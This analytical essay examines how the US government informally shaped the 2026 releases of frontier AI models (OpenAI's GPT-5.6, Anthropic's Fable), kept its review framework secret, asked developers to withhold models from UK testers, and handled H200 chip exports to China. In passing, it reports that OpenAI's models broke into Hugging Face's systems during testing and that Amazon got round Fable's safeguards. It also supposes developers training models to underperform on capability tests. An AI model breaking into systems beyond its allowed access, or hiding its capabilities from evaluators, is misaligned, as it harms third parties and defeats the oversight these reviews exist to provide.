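OpenAI described the government's role in its customer list in three ways within two days. In the memo, Altman wrote that the government was "approving" access. In the public post, OpenAI referred to partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". Wired reported that at a press briefing the same Friday, OpenAI executives said the company sent officials a list and got feedback on it, and that they couldn't share details of how the White House approved customers.

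A company that shares a list of proposed users with the government may be notifying it, consulting it, or seeking its approval for each name. Only the last gives the government a veto over who may use the product. The same emails could fit all three descriptions. What happened when officials disliked a name would show which one is accurate, but the published accounts don't mention such a case.

The memo is probably the best guide to how the arrangement worked, because Altman was telling employees what they would have to do. But he was also explaining a delay to people who wanted to release the model, so he had some reason to stress the government's part in it. OpenAI had the opposite incentive in its public post, where it argued that "this kind of government access process" shouldn't become the long-term default.

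OpenAI also gave two reasons in that post for starting small. Near the top, it said it was acting at the government's request. Further down, it said that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model. It had chosen stronger safeguards and "a phased release" because of this uncertainty and the jump in capabilities. Both reasons may be true, and OpenAI might have staged the release to some extent even without the request. The second reason also supports anyone who wants to say that the company made its own decision.

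### Three accounts of the same release

| | The limited preview in June | The public launch in July | Who stands behind the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The government asked for it, and OpenAI shared its partners' identities | It followed "many changes" and, according to Smillie, a green light from "US government leadership" | The company in its post and Altman on television; Smillie paraphrases the green light |
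| Unnamed sources | Two White House offices asked for it because of "Mythos-like" capability | The administration gave a green light after tests by CAISI | Nobody by name |
| White House | Officials "collaborate" with AI developers | "No such permission is required or granted" | An official who gave a statement, but whom Axios does not name |

OpenAI confirmed the request in writing, and Altman's remarks about changes are also on the record. His memo was leaked, but several outlets quoted it, and OpenAI's public statement is consistent with most of it.

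The evidence for the green light is weaker, but it goes beyond one anonymous source. Smillie reports that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from US government leadership. If her paraphrase is accurate, the White House was contradicting OpenAI as well as Axios's anonymous source. But her story does not quote OpenAI's words, and a company might say "we have the go-ahead" when it means that nobody is objecting any more.

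The denial was also anonymous. It carries more institutional weight than a leak because it came from a White House official, but no identifiable person would have to answer for it if it turned out to be misleading.

### Whether all three can be true

The White House official said that OpenAI needed no permission, that nobody granted any, and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

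The first is probably correct. The June order the official cited does not settle the matter, but nobody has publicly named another law that required a licence for GPT-5.6. There is also no report of Lutnick sending OpenAI a letter like the one he sent Anthropic.

The second reading depends on what counts as permission. If officials told OpenAI in early July that they had finished testing and no longer wanted it to hold back, they would have been withdrawing a request, which grants nothing in law. Most people would still call that a green light. The headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* (2026) fits both versions. On this reading, the source and the official were describing the same conversation, one in practical terms and the other in legal terms.

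The same distinction explains why Lutnick could write on 30 June that his department had worked to "approve" Fable. Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, was under a licence requirement, so the department had something to approve.

The third claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. If the government approved customers one at a time, OpenAI did not have sole control over the scope of the preview. The claim would then be true only in the limited sense that OpenAI chose to let officials decide and could have stopped at any time. How free that choice was depends on the consequences OpenAI would have faced for refusing.

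There is no public evidence that anyone threatened OpenAI, but its executives had reason to fear a ban even without a threat. Anthropic had received a binding order after it did not withdraw Fable on its own. That order was less than two weeks old and still in force when officials approached OpenAI about a model they put in the same class. OpenAI had also filed confidentially to go public, according to a wire report on CNA (2026), and a sudden ban on its flagship product would have made a bad first impression on investors.

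The parallel is limited because Fable was already in public use and Amazon had found a way round its safeguards, while GPT-5.6 had not been released and officials reported no comparable flaw in it. An order against OpenAI would therefore have been harder to justify. Some of OpenAI's cooperation also predates the pressure, as Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on this release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI presented its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*.

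All three accounts can be literally true if the White House was using "permission" in its legal sense. But the White House statement leaves out the request and the list of names, so a reader who knew only that statement would be misled.

Legal caution best explains the July wording, since clause 3(c) gives officials a reason to avoid the word "approval". Events in June look more like improvisation and divided authority. Two White House offices made the request, the Commerce Department did the testing, and Lutnick wanted every relevant agency to be satisfied. Axios reported that infighting over how strict and how mandatory the testing programme should be had already delayed the executive order by weeks. According to Gold, companies were confused about which agency was in charge. Officials may have found the resulting vagueness convenient, but nothing on the record shows they planned it.

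### What deniability was worth to each side

Neither party has explained its choice of words, so what it gained or lost from them is a matter of inference.

The government probably gained most from making no formal decision. A published refusal or a licence with conditions would have given somebody a document to challenge in court. Calling the decision OpenAI's own meant the company would take any blame if the model later helped an attacker. It also let the administration avoid admitting that it had begun to license AI after coming to office promising to deregulate it.

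In exchange, officials gave up some authority. They cannot easily take credit for making GPT-5.6 safe if they had no say in its release. The next developer that receives a request can also quote the official's statement that decisions rest "entirely with the companies" and ask whether the official meant it.

An informal request was much better for OpenAI than an order. The company could show the government that it cooperated, keep a predictable launch date and tell everyone else that it objected to the process. Applying for a licence would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue later that none was necessary.

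But that reservation may not have lasted long. By launch week, Altman was calling the talks "a very productive process" and "our first time through it", according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026), and he expected the next model's passage to be smoother. OpenAI was no longer talking about a single exception, though it could still oppose customer-by-customer approval while accepting government testing.

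OpenAI also has no published decision to hold officials to if they change their minds about GPT-5.6.

The customers left off the list were in a worse position than either OpenAI or the government. If one complained, OpenAI might say that the government was approving access, while the government could say that the scope of the release was up to OpenAI. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan worried that, without published criteria or an appeal process, officials could favour some companies over others and leave those excluded with no legal recourse.

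Despite the denial, The Next Web's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to everyone after the US government signed off* (2026) reported as fact on 9 July that OpenAI had received the administration's approval.

### The objections and the administration's answer

David Sacks, who had publicly explained the administration's position on Fable in mid-June, objected on competitive grounds. He wrote on X that President Trump had declared a year earlier that the United States was in a global AI race and would win it by being pro-innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) describes the worry that American developers could face a government speed limit that Chinese developers don't. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced so quickly because developers kept leapfrogging one another.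 Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the restrictions "hugely bearish" for investors.

A staged release delays sales but does not stop a developer from training its next model. Mowshowitz, a critic of the policy, made this point against the competitiveness argument. He put the American lead over China at roughly nine months. If releases take two months longer, the public gets American models that are seven months ahead instead of nine, and the loss does not grow with each new model. He also thought the first few weeks were mostly "free", because developers need some of that time for other work anyway. OpenAI's plans support this, since it intended to spend two more weeks before the launch having people attack the model's safeguards.

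On these figures, one 13-day delay did little damage. OpenAI lost selling time, and Meta and SpaceXAI both released updated models in launch week, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Sacks has a stronger case if delays become long or unpredictable. His case is also stronger in cybersecurity, because Axios reported two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models. If that is right, the nine-month lead does not apply to the capability that worried officials, and holding back an American model protects less than it appears to.

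Others objected to the lack of law and procedure. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepted that the government may recall dangerous products but called its approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless". He was speaking about Fable, before the GPT-5.6 request became public, but his complaint about opacity applies at least as well to GPT-5.6, for which officials issued no document. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argued that an "informal" licensing regime had existed in the country since Mythos, with no consistent rules or firm limits on state power.

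Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", built by repurposing existing legal powers. That description fits the order against Anthropic well, but it fits the GPT-5.6 release less well because the government does not seem to have invoked any legal power there.

Mowshowitz's main objection was that the White House would decide case by case, without set rules and out of public view, who could use the best models. He feared that officials would use access as leverage for unrelated purposes and would confine early access almost entirely to Americans. He did not oppose all government involvement, and three weeks earlier had given the June order guarded support as better than nothing, while warning that it handed the executive branch nearly unlimited leverage. He thought the White House would have made the same demand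 of OpenAI without the order, and might still be restrained by a formal process.

The administration responds that participation is voluntary. Axios noted in July that Trump had not invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. President Biden had used the act to make AI companies disclose information to the government, which Republicans and the industry regarded as an overreach.

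The comparison helps the administration less than it might hope. Biden's requirement was mandatory, but it only required developers to provide information. It rested on a named statute, so its opponents knew what to attack, and Trump rescinded it on his first day in office. The GPT-5.6 arrangement was formally optional, yet for two weeks it determined which companies could use a commercial product.

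Describing such requests as "voluntary" does not answer the objection Mowshowitz had already raised in his comments on the June order: "good luck dealing with the consequences if you tell the President no". The administration's claim would be easier to believe if a developer with a model of this class had refused a request and then launched without trouble. The closest case is Anthropic's conduct on 12 June, and the company lost both of its models that night.

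## The federal review framework that was not published

Eight days after GPT-5.6 reached the public, CNBC reported that it was becoming general practice for the government to have a say in who received a new model. Two people familiar with the matter said in the story, which ChinaTechNews reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. Until then, Anthropic had decided who got access through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI through Daybreak, a similar programme for its cybersecurity model. A White House official replied that the government doesn't provide approvals for private companies' AI releases, and repeated the statement from the GPT-5.6 dispute that timing and scope are up to the companies.

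CNBC linked the change to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House had launched that week to find and fix software vulnerabilities with private companies. According to one person, it would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could have new models. The June executive order provides for a clearinghouse, but Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* lists its tasks as coordinating the search for vulnerabilities, validating them and getting patches distributed, not choosing a model's users. The claim about Gold Eagle goes well beyond the order and depends on anonymous sources. It was also partly a forecast, since CNBC's source said that future rollouts would require explicit approval of the partners. The official was describing what the government did at the time, so the official and the source could both have been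 right in July.

Developers hoped for a clearer answer from the voluntary framework due by 1 August.

### A finished text and a closed meeting

On Monday 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

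The next day officials went through the text with invited companies and told them that the White House would not publish it. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies" among those present. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes a handful of firms. Ashley Gold later reported in Semafor's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their conversations. These accounts are consistent if a few small firms attended, but nobody has published an attendance list. Forlini also calls the text a "current draft" and was unsure whether it was final.

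Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, so even the invited companies are working largely from memory. If, for example, an official later asks for 45 days with a model and a company remembers the text as allowing 30, the company has no copy to cite. The official can reply that the company misremembers or that the terms have changed.

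### What leaked

Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous people who attended the meetings or heard about them. In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, they describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights (the numbers, set during training, that make the model work) private and sells access to the model, whereas anyone can download the weights of an open model. The exclusion of open models is the best-supported detail, because three people familiar with the discussions described it, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*, a summary of another press report.

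The other two parts of the definition, "state of the art" and "national security risk", are vague. One source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean". That may be good enough for OpenAI or Anthropic, whose next flagship models will obviously qualify, but it is much less helpful to a company in fourth or fifth place. Developers also overtake one another so often that a model could be state of the art when its training ends but not when it launches.

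The leaked definition is also hard to reconcile with the June order. The order makes coverage depend on the NSA's classified measure of cyber capability, so an open model could score above the threshold and still fall outside the framework. Perhaps developers use the framework's definition only to decide when to come forward, and the NSA's measurement then determines whether the model is covered, but none of the published accounts explains how the two tests relate.

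Leaving out open models is odd from a security standpoint, because developers can't recall weights once others have downloaded them, so a review before release would seem to matter more. But Chinese developers publish strong open models that the framework can't reach, so holding back American ones might do little for security. Officials may also have had commercial reasons. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, Nvidia staff took part in the meetings, and the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who advocates open models, had met President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick the week before. Huang therefore had access to the administration, but that doesn't establish that he secured the exclusion.

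The framework reportedly also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after developers release them. Like clause 3(c) of the June order, this limits only how officials can interpret the document that contains it. It does not rule out restrictions before release, or action by the Commerce Department under other laws.

According to Axios' sources, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment for up to 30 days, restrict which employees could use it and log everyone who did. Axios doesn't specify whose employees these are, but they are probably the government's, since the order calls for safeguards against insider risk while officials have a model. The sources also said that officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

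Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. A nearly finished model gives reviewers a better idea of what customers will get, but it leaves less time to fix any problems they find, and reviewing it doesn't address accidents earlier in development. One such accident had already happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The version that companies saw in August included no process for reporting such incidents to the public, though this doesn't rule out confidential reports to the government. Axios cites the EU's AI Act as a contrast, but even that law requires developers to report serious incidents to regulators, not the public.

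### What the order required to be secret

The White House withheld both classified and unclassified material, but the text in the Federal Register shows that the order accounts only for withholding the classified material.

| | What the June order provides | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of cyber capability | The benchmarking process is classified | Kept them secret |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model | Officials set it through the classified process and share assessments "as appropriate" | Kept it secret |
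| Framework for voluntary review | Officials design it with developers; the order neither classifies it nor requires publication | Showed it to invited companies and withheld it from everyone else |
| Trusted partners | Developers and the government select them together; the order gives no criteria | Announced no list or criteria |

Officials did not claim otherwise. The White House official who spoke to Axios on 3 August said that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is a correct reading of the order, but it also means that officials chose to withhold the framework when the order did not require them to.

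The secrecy was deliberate, since officials announced it to the companies and banned photographs. It is less clear that they wanted the terms to be vague. The White House gave Semafor no reason for keeping the text private, and Forlini could not establish whether the motive was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. The terms may be undefined because the work is unfinished. In September, an official told Axios that the White House was still working with companies on implementation, and a review shared among several offices is likely to leave some points unsettled. Semafor also reported that officials told companies in August they would hold a public event to promote the framework, which suggests they did not want it to go unnoticed.

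### A developer that was not invited

A company that was not at the August meeting might have almost finished a closed model with strong hacking skills. From the June order and the press reports, it could tell that the framework probably wouldn't apply if it published the weights. It could also tell that a model far behind the leaders is probably exempt, because Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the process.

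If the model is close to the leading ones, the company can only guess. It can run public hacking tests and compare the results with those of Mythos or GPT-5.6, since officials are known to have cared about the release of those models. But the NSA's tests are classified and may measure skills that public tests miss.

The order lets the company ask officials whether its model is covered. But Axios' sources listed how to engage the government among the questions still unanswered, so the company may not know which office to approach. It also cannot tell whether officials would expect it to delay the launch until they replied.

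A developer can estimate part of the delay. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release timetables should allow for up to 30 days of government access. If access took the full 30 days, a company that expects a rival to overtake it in three months would lose about a third of its lead, unless it could run the review alongside its own final tests. The partners-only stage, which has no fixed length, would add to the delay.

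The potential loss from a leak is harder to estimate. The weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and according to Mondaq, the order deferred the specific safeguards for weights and trade secrets. If officials have since written those safeguards down, the company can't read the document. It would have to accept the terms unseen or negotiate with officials who, unlike the company, know what its competitors agreed to.

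The law on refusal is clearer than the likely consequences. According to an analysis in Just Security, a legal-affairs journal, the administration could not lawfully have made licensing mandatory without an existing statute, which the order doesn't rely on, or a new one from Congress, and courts would quickly stop an attempt that had neither. A company that launches without asking therefore breaks no published rule. However, ten days after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department used a statute against Fable without having to call the result a licence to release.

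For this reason, several commentators share Mowshowitz's doubt that a developer can safely refuse. Mondaq's article predicts that the risk of national security scrutiny and reputational damage will make participation close to mandatory. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to all future frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) takes a similar view and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation. But both cases came before the framework existed. No developer is publicly known to have refused a review under it, so the consequences of refusing are still uncertain.

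Let *D* be the company's total cost of submitting the model for review, *L* its loss if the government forces the model off the market after launch, and *r* the amount by which a prior review lowers the chance of that happening. Submitting is worthwhile if *rL* > *D*. If a forced withdrawal would cost ten times as much as the review, the review has to lower the chance of withdrawal by more than ten percentage points.

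The company can roughly estimate *D* and get some idea of *L* from Fable's 19 days off the market. It has very little evidence about *r*. Anthropic submitted Fable for testing and the model still came off the market, which suggests that *r* is small. OpenAI did what officials asked and was able to launch two weeks later, which suggests that *r* is large. The invited companies don't know *r* either, but they have read the terms that determine much of *D*.

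A company could also avoid the review by publishing the model's weights. Few companies would give up the income from a closed model just to avoid a month of review, though the review might be the deciding factor for one that was already undecided.

According to Semafor, people in the industry worried that firms outside the briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about the process. If they are right, the developers the government knows least about will also be the least likely to submit their models. A company with a lot to lose may do the opposite and submit a model that officials never wanted to see.

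### The request about British testers

The framework's terms also matter to allied governments. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had reviewed them. A Reuters story, published by CNA as *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, cites a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, one of the two offices behind the June request to OpenAI.

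The senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying this was "because they're American companies" and because it "has been our policy" with every new frontier model. Bloomberg's story, which Business Standard ran as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, instead calls the request a change in US policy. Neither story cites a published document that would settle which description is right.

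The stated reason makes some sense. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software endangers anyone who hasn't yet fixed them, and each extra organisation that holds the model is another place it could leak from. But AISI tests models to find such dangers, and it had already tested Fable before its launch in June. The official did not say what, if anything, had gone wrong with the earlier arrangement.

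Taken literally, the request concerns only the order of testing. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship that OpenAI released in September, before its release, which is compatible with the request if American officials had tested it first. But if a developer submits a nearly finished model and the American review takes the full 30 days before launch, the British testers have no time left.

Anthropic had not given AISI its newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it described as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". The fullest secondhand report of the Politico story, enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, adds that Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners, and that it declined to comment on the request. Anthropic's wording does not make clear whether officials told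 it to leave out the British. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the company "declined" to submit a model for the second time in a month, which makes the decision sound like its own. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

enikos.gr's account also describes the companies' dilemma as a choice between withholding models from AISI and displeasing the White House. That is informal pressure in its ordinary form, since no published rule stops a developer from giving AISI a model.

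A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. In public, the British government said only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and both companies, and that no country could tackle these risks alone. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already told a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's latest model but had tested Astra. Britain had little to gain from a public quarrel, because AISI depends on voluntary access and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was in New York that week arguing that it should have a leading role in AI regulation and safety worldwide.

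None of this settles whether an ally counts as a trusted partner. In August, when Axios asked whether foreign governments would qualify, the European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond. The September request follows the order's sequence, in which the US government has a covered model before "other trusted partners" do. That is equally consistent with Britain being a trusted partner that has to wait and with Britain having no status under the framework and receiving models only when officials don't object. The senior official's use of "partners" doesn't clarify Britain's status, because people routinely use the word for allies.

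As a trusted partner, AISI could plan on receiving models at a known stage, but as an ally without that status it would have to ask each time.

### Whether the White House should publish it

Officials haven't publicly made a detailed case for secrecy, but one is easy to construct. If the threshold were public, a developer could train a model to score just below it, perhaps by suppressing the tested skills but not related ones. Anyone who had the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them. A foreign government could also learn which kinds of attack the NSA considers most dangerous and adapt its own models or hacking tools to avoid them.

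This is a good argument for hiding the tests but a weaker one for hiding the threshold. A US developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily tell when to ask for a review, and a Chinese developer doesn't need American approval. The argument hardly applies to the framework, because an adversary gains nothing obvious from learning which office receives a model, how long the review lasts or how a company can appeal.

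Officials might have other reasons to withhold those parts. Naming participants could reveal that a company is about to release a model. A published definition could be out of date within months, and each revision would attract attention. Publication would also let companies and courts check officials' actions against the text, though the government is unlikely to give that as a reason for secrecy.

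Critics mostly accept that some secrecy is necessary, so the disagreement is about the unclassified part of the framework. On 9 September a coalition of more than two dozen organisations, led by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked President Trump to release the framework. In their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), they conceded that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold portions, but wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute would likewise withhold anything that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but would publish the definition of a covered model and the evaluation criteria.

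The signatories' main economic complaint is that secrecy hurts smaller and open-source developers and entrenches the largest ones. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, makes the same complaint and calls the framework an incumbent advantage. That fairly describes the drafting, in which three leading companies commented on rules that would also apply to their future competitors. But if the leaks are accurate, most of the excluded firms are exempt from review, so they lose little by not seeing the framework. The harm falls on closed developers who are catching up with the leaders, and on companies that want to become trusted partners but don't know what would qualify them.

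Londoño's stronger point is that an unpublished framework makes the review hard to trust. People want an independent review because it gives them a second opinion on a developer's safety claims. If nobody outside knows what the reviewers looked for or whether they were competent, a favourable result adds little, and an unfavourable one looks politically motivated. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the harm if the government let the model through. He writes that the framework won't name the trusted partners, but Axios reported only that their identity was unclear.

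The Center for American Progress argues that, without public rules, the administration could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. The example is hypothetical, and the think tank presents no evidence of such favouritism. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, the lack of public rules is a real weakness, because an organisation might never learn that officials had considered it, let alone why they rejected it.

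The critics don't agree on what should replace the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was heading for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a review system with clear requirements. The system would include a temporary power to restrict models, and that power would be subject to disclosure and judicial review. Both organisations signed the September letter. Publication would let each of them argue about the actual terms, and that alone may explain why such different groups agreed on it.

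### Attempts to obtain the text

In August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy (2026) filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the complete framework and for records that would identify the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews. According to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group sued on 1 September to enforce the request, naming as defendants the Treasury, the Commerce Department and two White House offices, those for science and technology policy and for cyber policy. In a motion filed with the suit, it said that the agencies had not substantively responded.

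The order does not address classification, which could affect whether the framework can be withheld. An agency can refuse to release properly classified records, but to withhold an unclassified framework it would need another exemption, such as the one for confidential business information. That exemption might cover a company's trade secrets or launch plans, but it would be harder to apply to a definition the government wrote itself.

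Protect Democracy requested both the framework's text and the legal authority for it, and the second request may be more revealing. In its complaint, the group argues that the government is applying the framework "pursuant to unknown legal authorities". If officials reply that they need no authority because participation is voluntary, developers will have that answer in writing. If officials name a statute instead, developers will know which power they might face if they refuse.

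Several senators also wrote to the administration asking for information about the framework. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, reported in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. The open questions he listed included which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

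On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met companies that had signed a separate White House accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates the White House gave for outside audits and internal controls, but no White House mention of the framework. As far as the public record shows, the framework had still not been published.

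## Nvidia's H200 chips: a US permission and China's unwritten answer

A Chinese company that wanted Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running AI models, needed consent from both the US and Chinese governments, while an American developer with a new model had to satisfy only one government. Of the two consents the Chinese company needed, only the American one rested on a published rule.

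President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could ship the H200 to "approved customers" in China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Until then, Nvidia's H20 was the best AI chip that Chinese companies could legally buy from the United States. The H200 is almost six times as powerful, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia's H200 chips* (2025).

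The H20 had already shown that US permission to sell a chip did not guarantee sales in China. The Commerce Department stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*. Chinese authorities then told AI companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it.

### What Washington permitted

BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, put Trump's announcement into effect on 15 January 2026 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Previously, BIS presumed that it would refuse a licence to export such chips to China or Macau. It now considers each application on its merits if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth. The exporter must also certify, among other things, that:

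- total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of what American customers receive for use at home;
- the exports won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them;
- the buyer will screen its own customers, so that barred users can't reach the chips remotely;
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample of each shipment before it leaves.

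Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from outside the United States. The chips therefore have to pass through the United States, where the laboratory can test them and the government can collect a 25% tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the tariff accompanied the rule and uses the same performance thresholds.

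The detour may have made the chips less welcome. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* links the detour to a reported worry in Beijing that the chips contain hidden vulnerabilities.

The American conditions were public, but the rule itself granted no licences. The public learned from the press which firms had met the conditions. In May, Reuters reported that the department had cleared ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each.

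### What Chinese officials reportedly told buyers

In response to Trump's announcement, China's foreign ministry said only that the country valued cooperation with the United States. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* relayed a report by The Information that officials from the state planning agency and the industry ministry had privately asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted and what for. Sources said the officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. In early January, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* (Nusca, 2026) relayed a report that officials had asked companies to pause orders.

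Officials went further in the week BIS issued its rule. According to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*, a Reuters story, customs authorities told customs agents that H200s could not enter the country. On Tuesday 13 January, officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person called the wording so severe that it was "basically a ban for now". The officials gave no reasons and did not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure.

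Later that month, Reuters reported that China had agreed to import several hundred thousand H200s, the first of them for three unnamed internet companies. None of the chips had arrived by May. Engadget, citing Reuters, reported that buyers had pulled back after the Chinese government issued new guidance in response to unspecified changes on the American side.

On 14 July, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs that "there have been minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that the "very small quantity" he described covered both mainland China and Hong Kong.

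Beijing loosened its position slightly that summer. In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. By 19 August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US-licensed allowance was up to 100,000 chips, not the 75,000 reported in May, and that most of it had to stay outside the mainland.

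In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* also reports that several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

| When | What officials reportedly said | Who reported it | Public response from the authorities |
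|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Estimate your demand and wait for a decision | The Information, from unnamed sources | The foreign ministry said that China values cooperation |
| Early January 2026 | Pause your orders | A press report relayed by Nusca | None known |
| 13–14 January | H200s may not enter; don't buy them unless necessary | Reuters in The Standard, from unnamed sources | Three agencies did not respond |
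| Late January | Several hundred thousand may enter | Reuters, relayed by Engadget | None known |
| By May | New guidance, after which buyers pulled back | Reuters, relayed by Engadget | None known |
| July | You may buy limited numbers for training; prefer Chinese chips for running models | The Information, relayed by CNA | Two agencies did not respond when Reuters asked about imports in November |
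| August | Small batches may enter case by case; the rest stay outside the mainland | James | None known |

Beijing is not known to have published any of these instructions or denied giving them. But deliveries support the general picture, because it would otherwise be hard to explain why companies that had ordered over two million H200s received so few.

The volumes are less certain. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on 25 October. That equals about 89,000 H200s at the price Reuters' sources gave in December, about $27,000 per chip, or fewer if some of the revenue came from other Hopper products. This fits with several companies receiving about 10,000 each. But 600,000 chips at the same price would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times Nvidia's reported sales. If Kessler was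 right in July that hardly any had reached Hong Kong, most of the stockpile must have arrived later, largely in the quarter those sales cover. Perhaps Nvidia had shipped many of the chips without yet counting them as sold, or the two sources overestimated the stockpile.

Hong Kong is a convenient place to store the chips. It has its own customs border with the mainland, so chips kept there have not entered the market that Beijing is restricting. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for China can cover it. BIS still refuses, by default, exports to Chinese companies' sites in most other places.

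### How a spoken instruction works

Of the two mid-January instructions, the one telling companies not to buy was informal pressure, which they could perhaps have resisted at the risk of official displeasure. The one to customs agents, probably the brokers who file companies' import papers, left buyers no such choice, because a chip that no agent will declare stays outside the country.

The exception for necessary purchases gave officials further control. Because "necessary" has no written definition, a cautious company has to ask before each order. Officials can then allow one purchase and discourage another without explaining the difference, and a company they turn down may not know that they approved a competitor's order.

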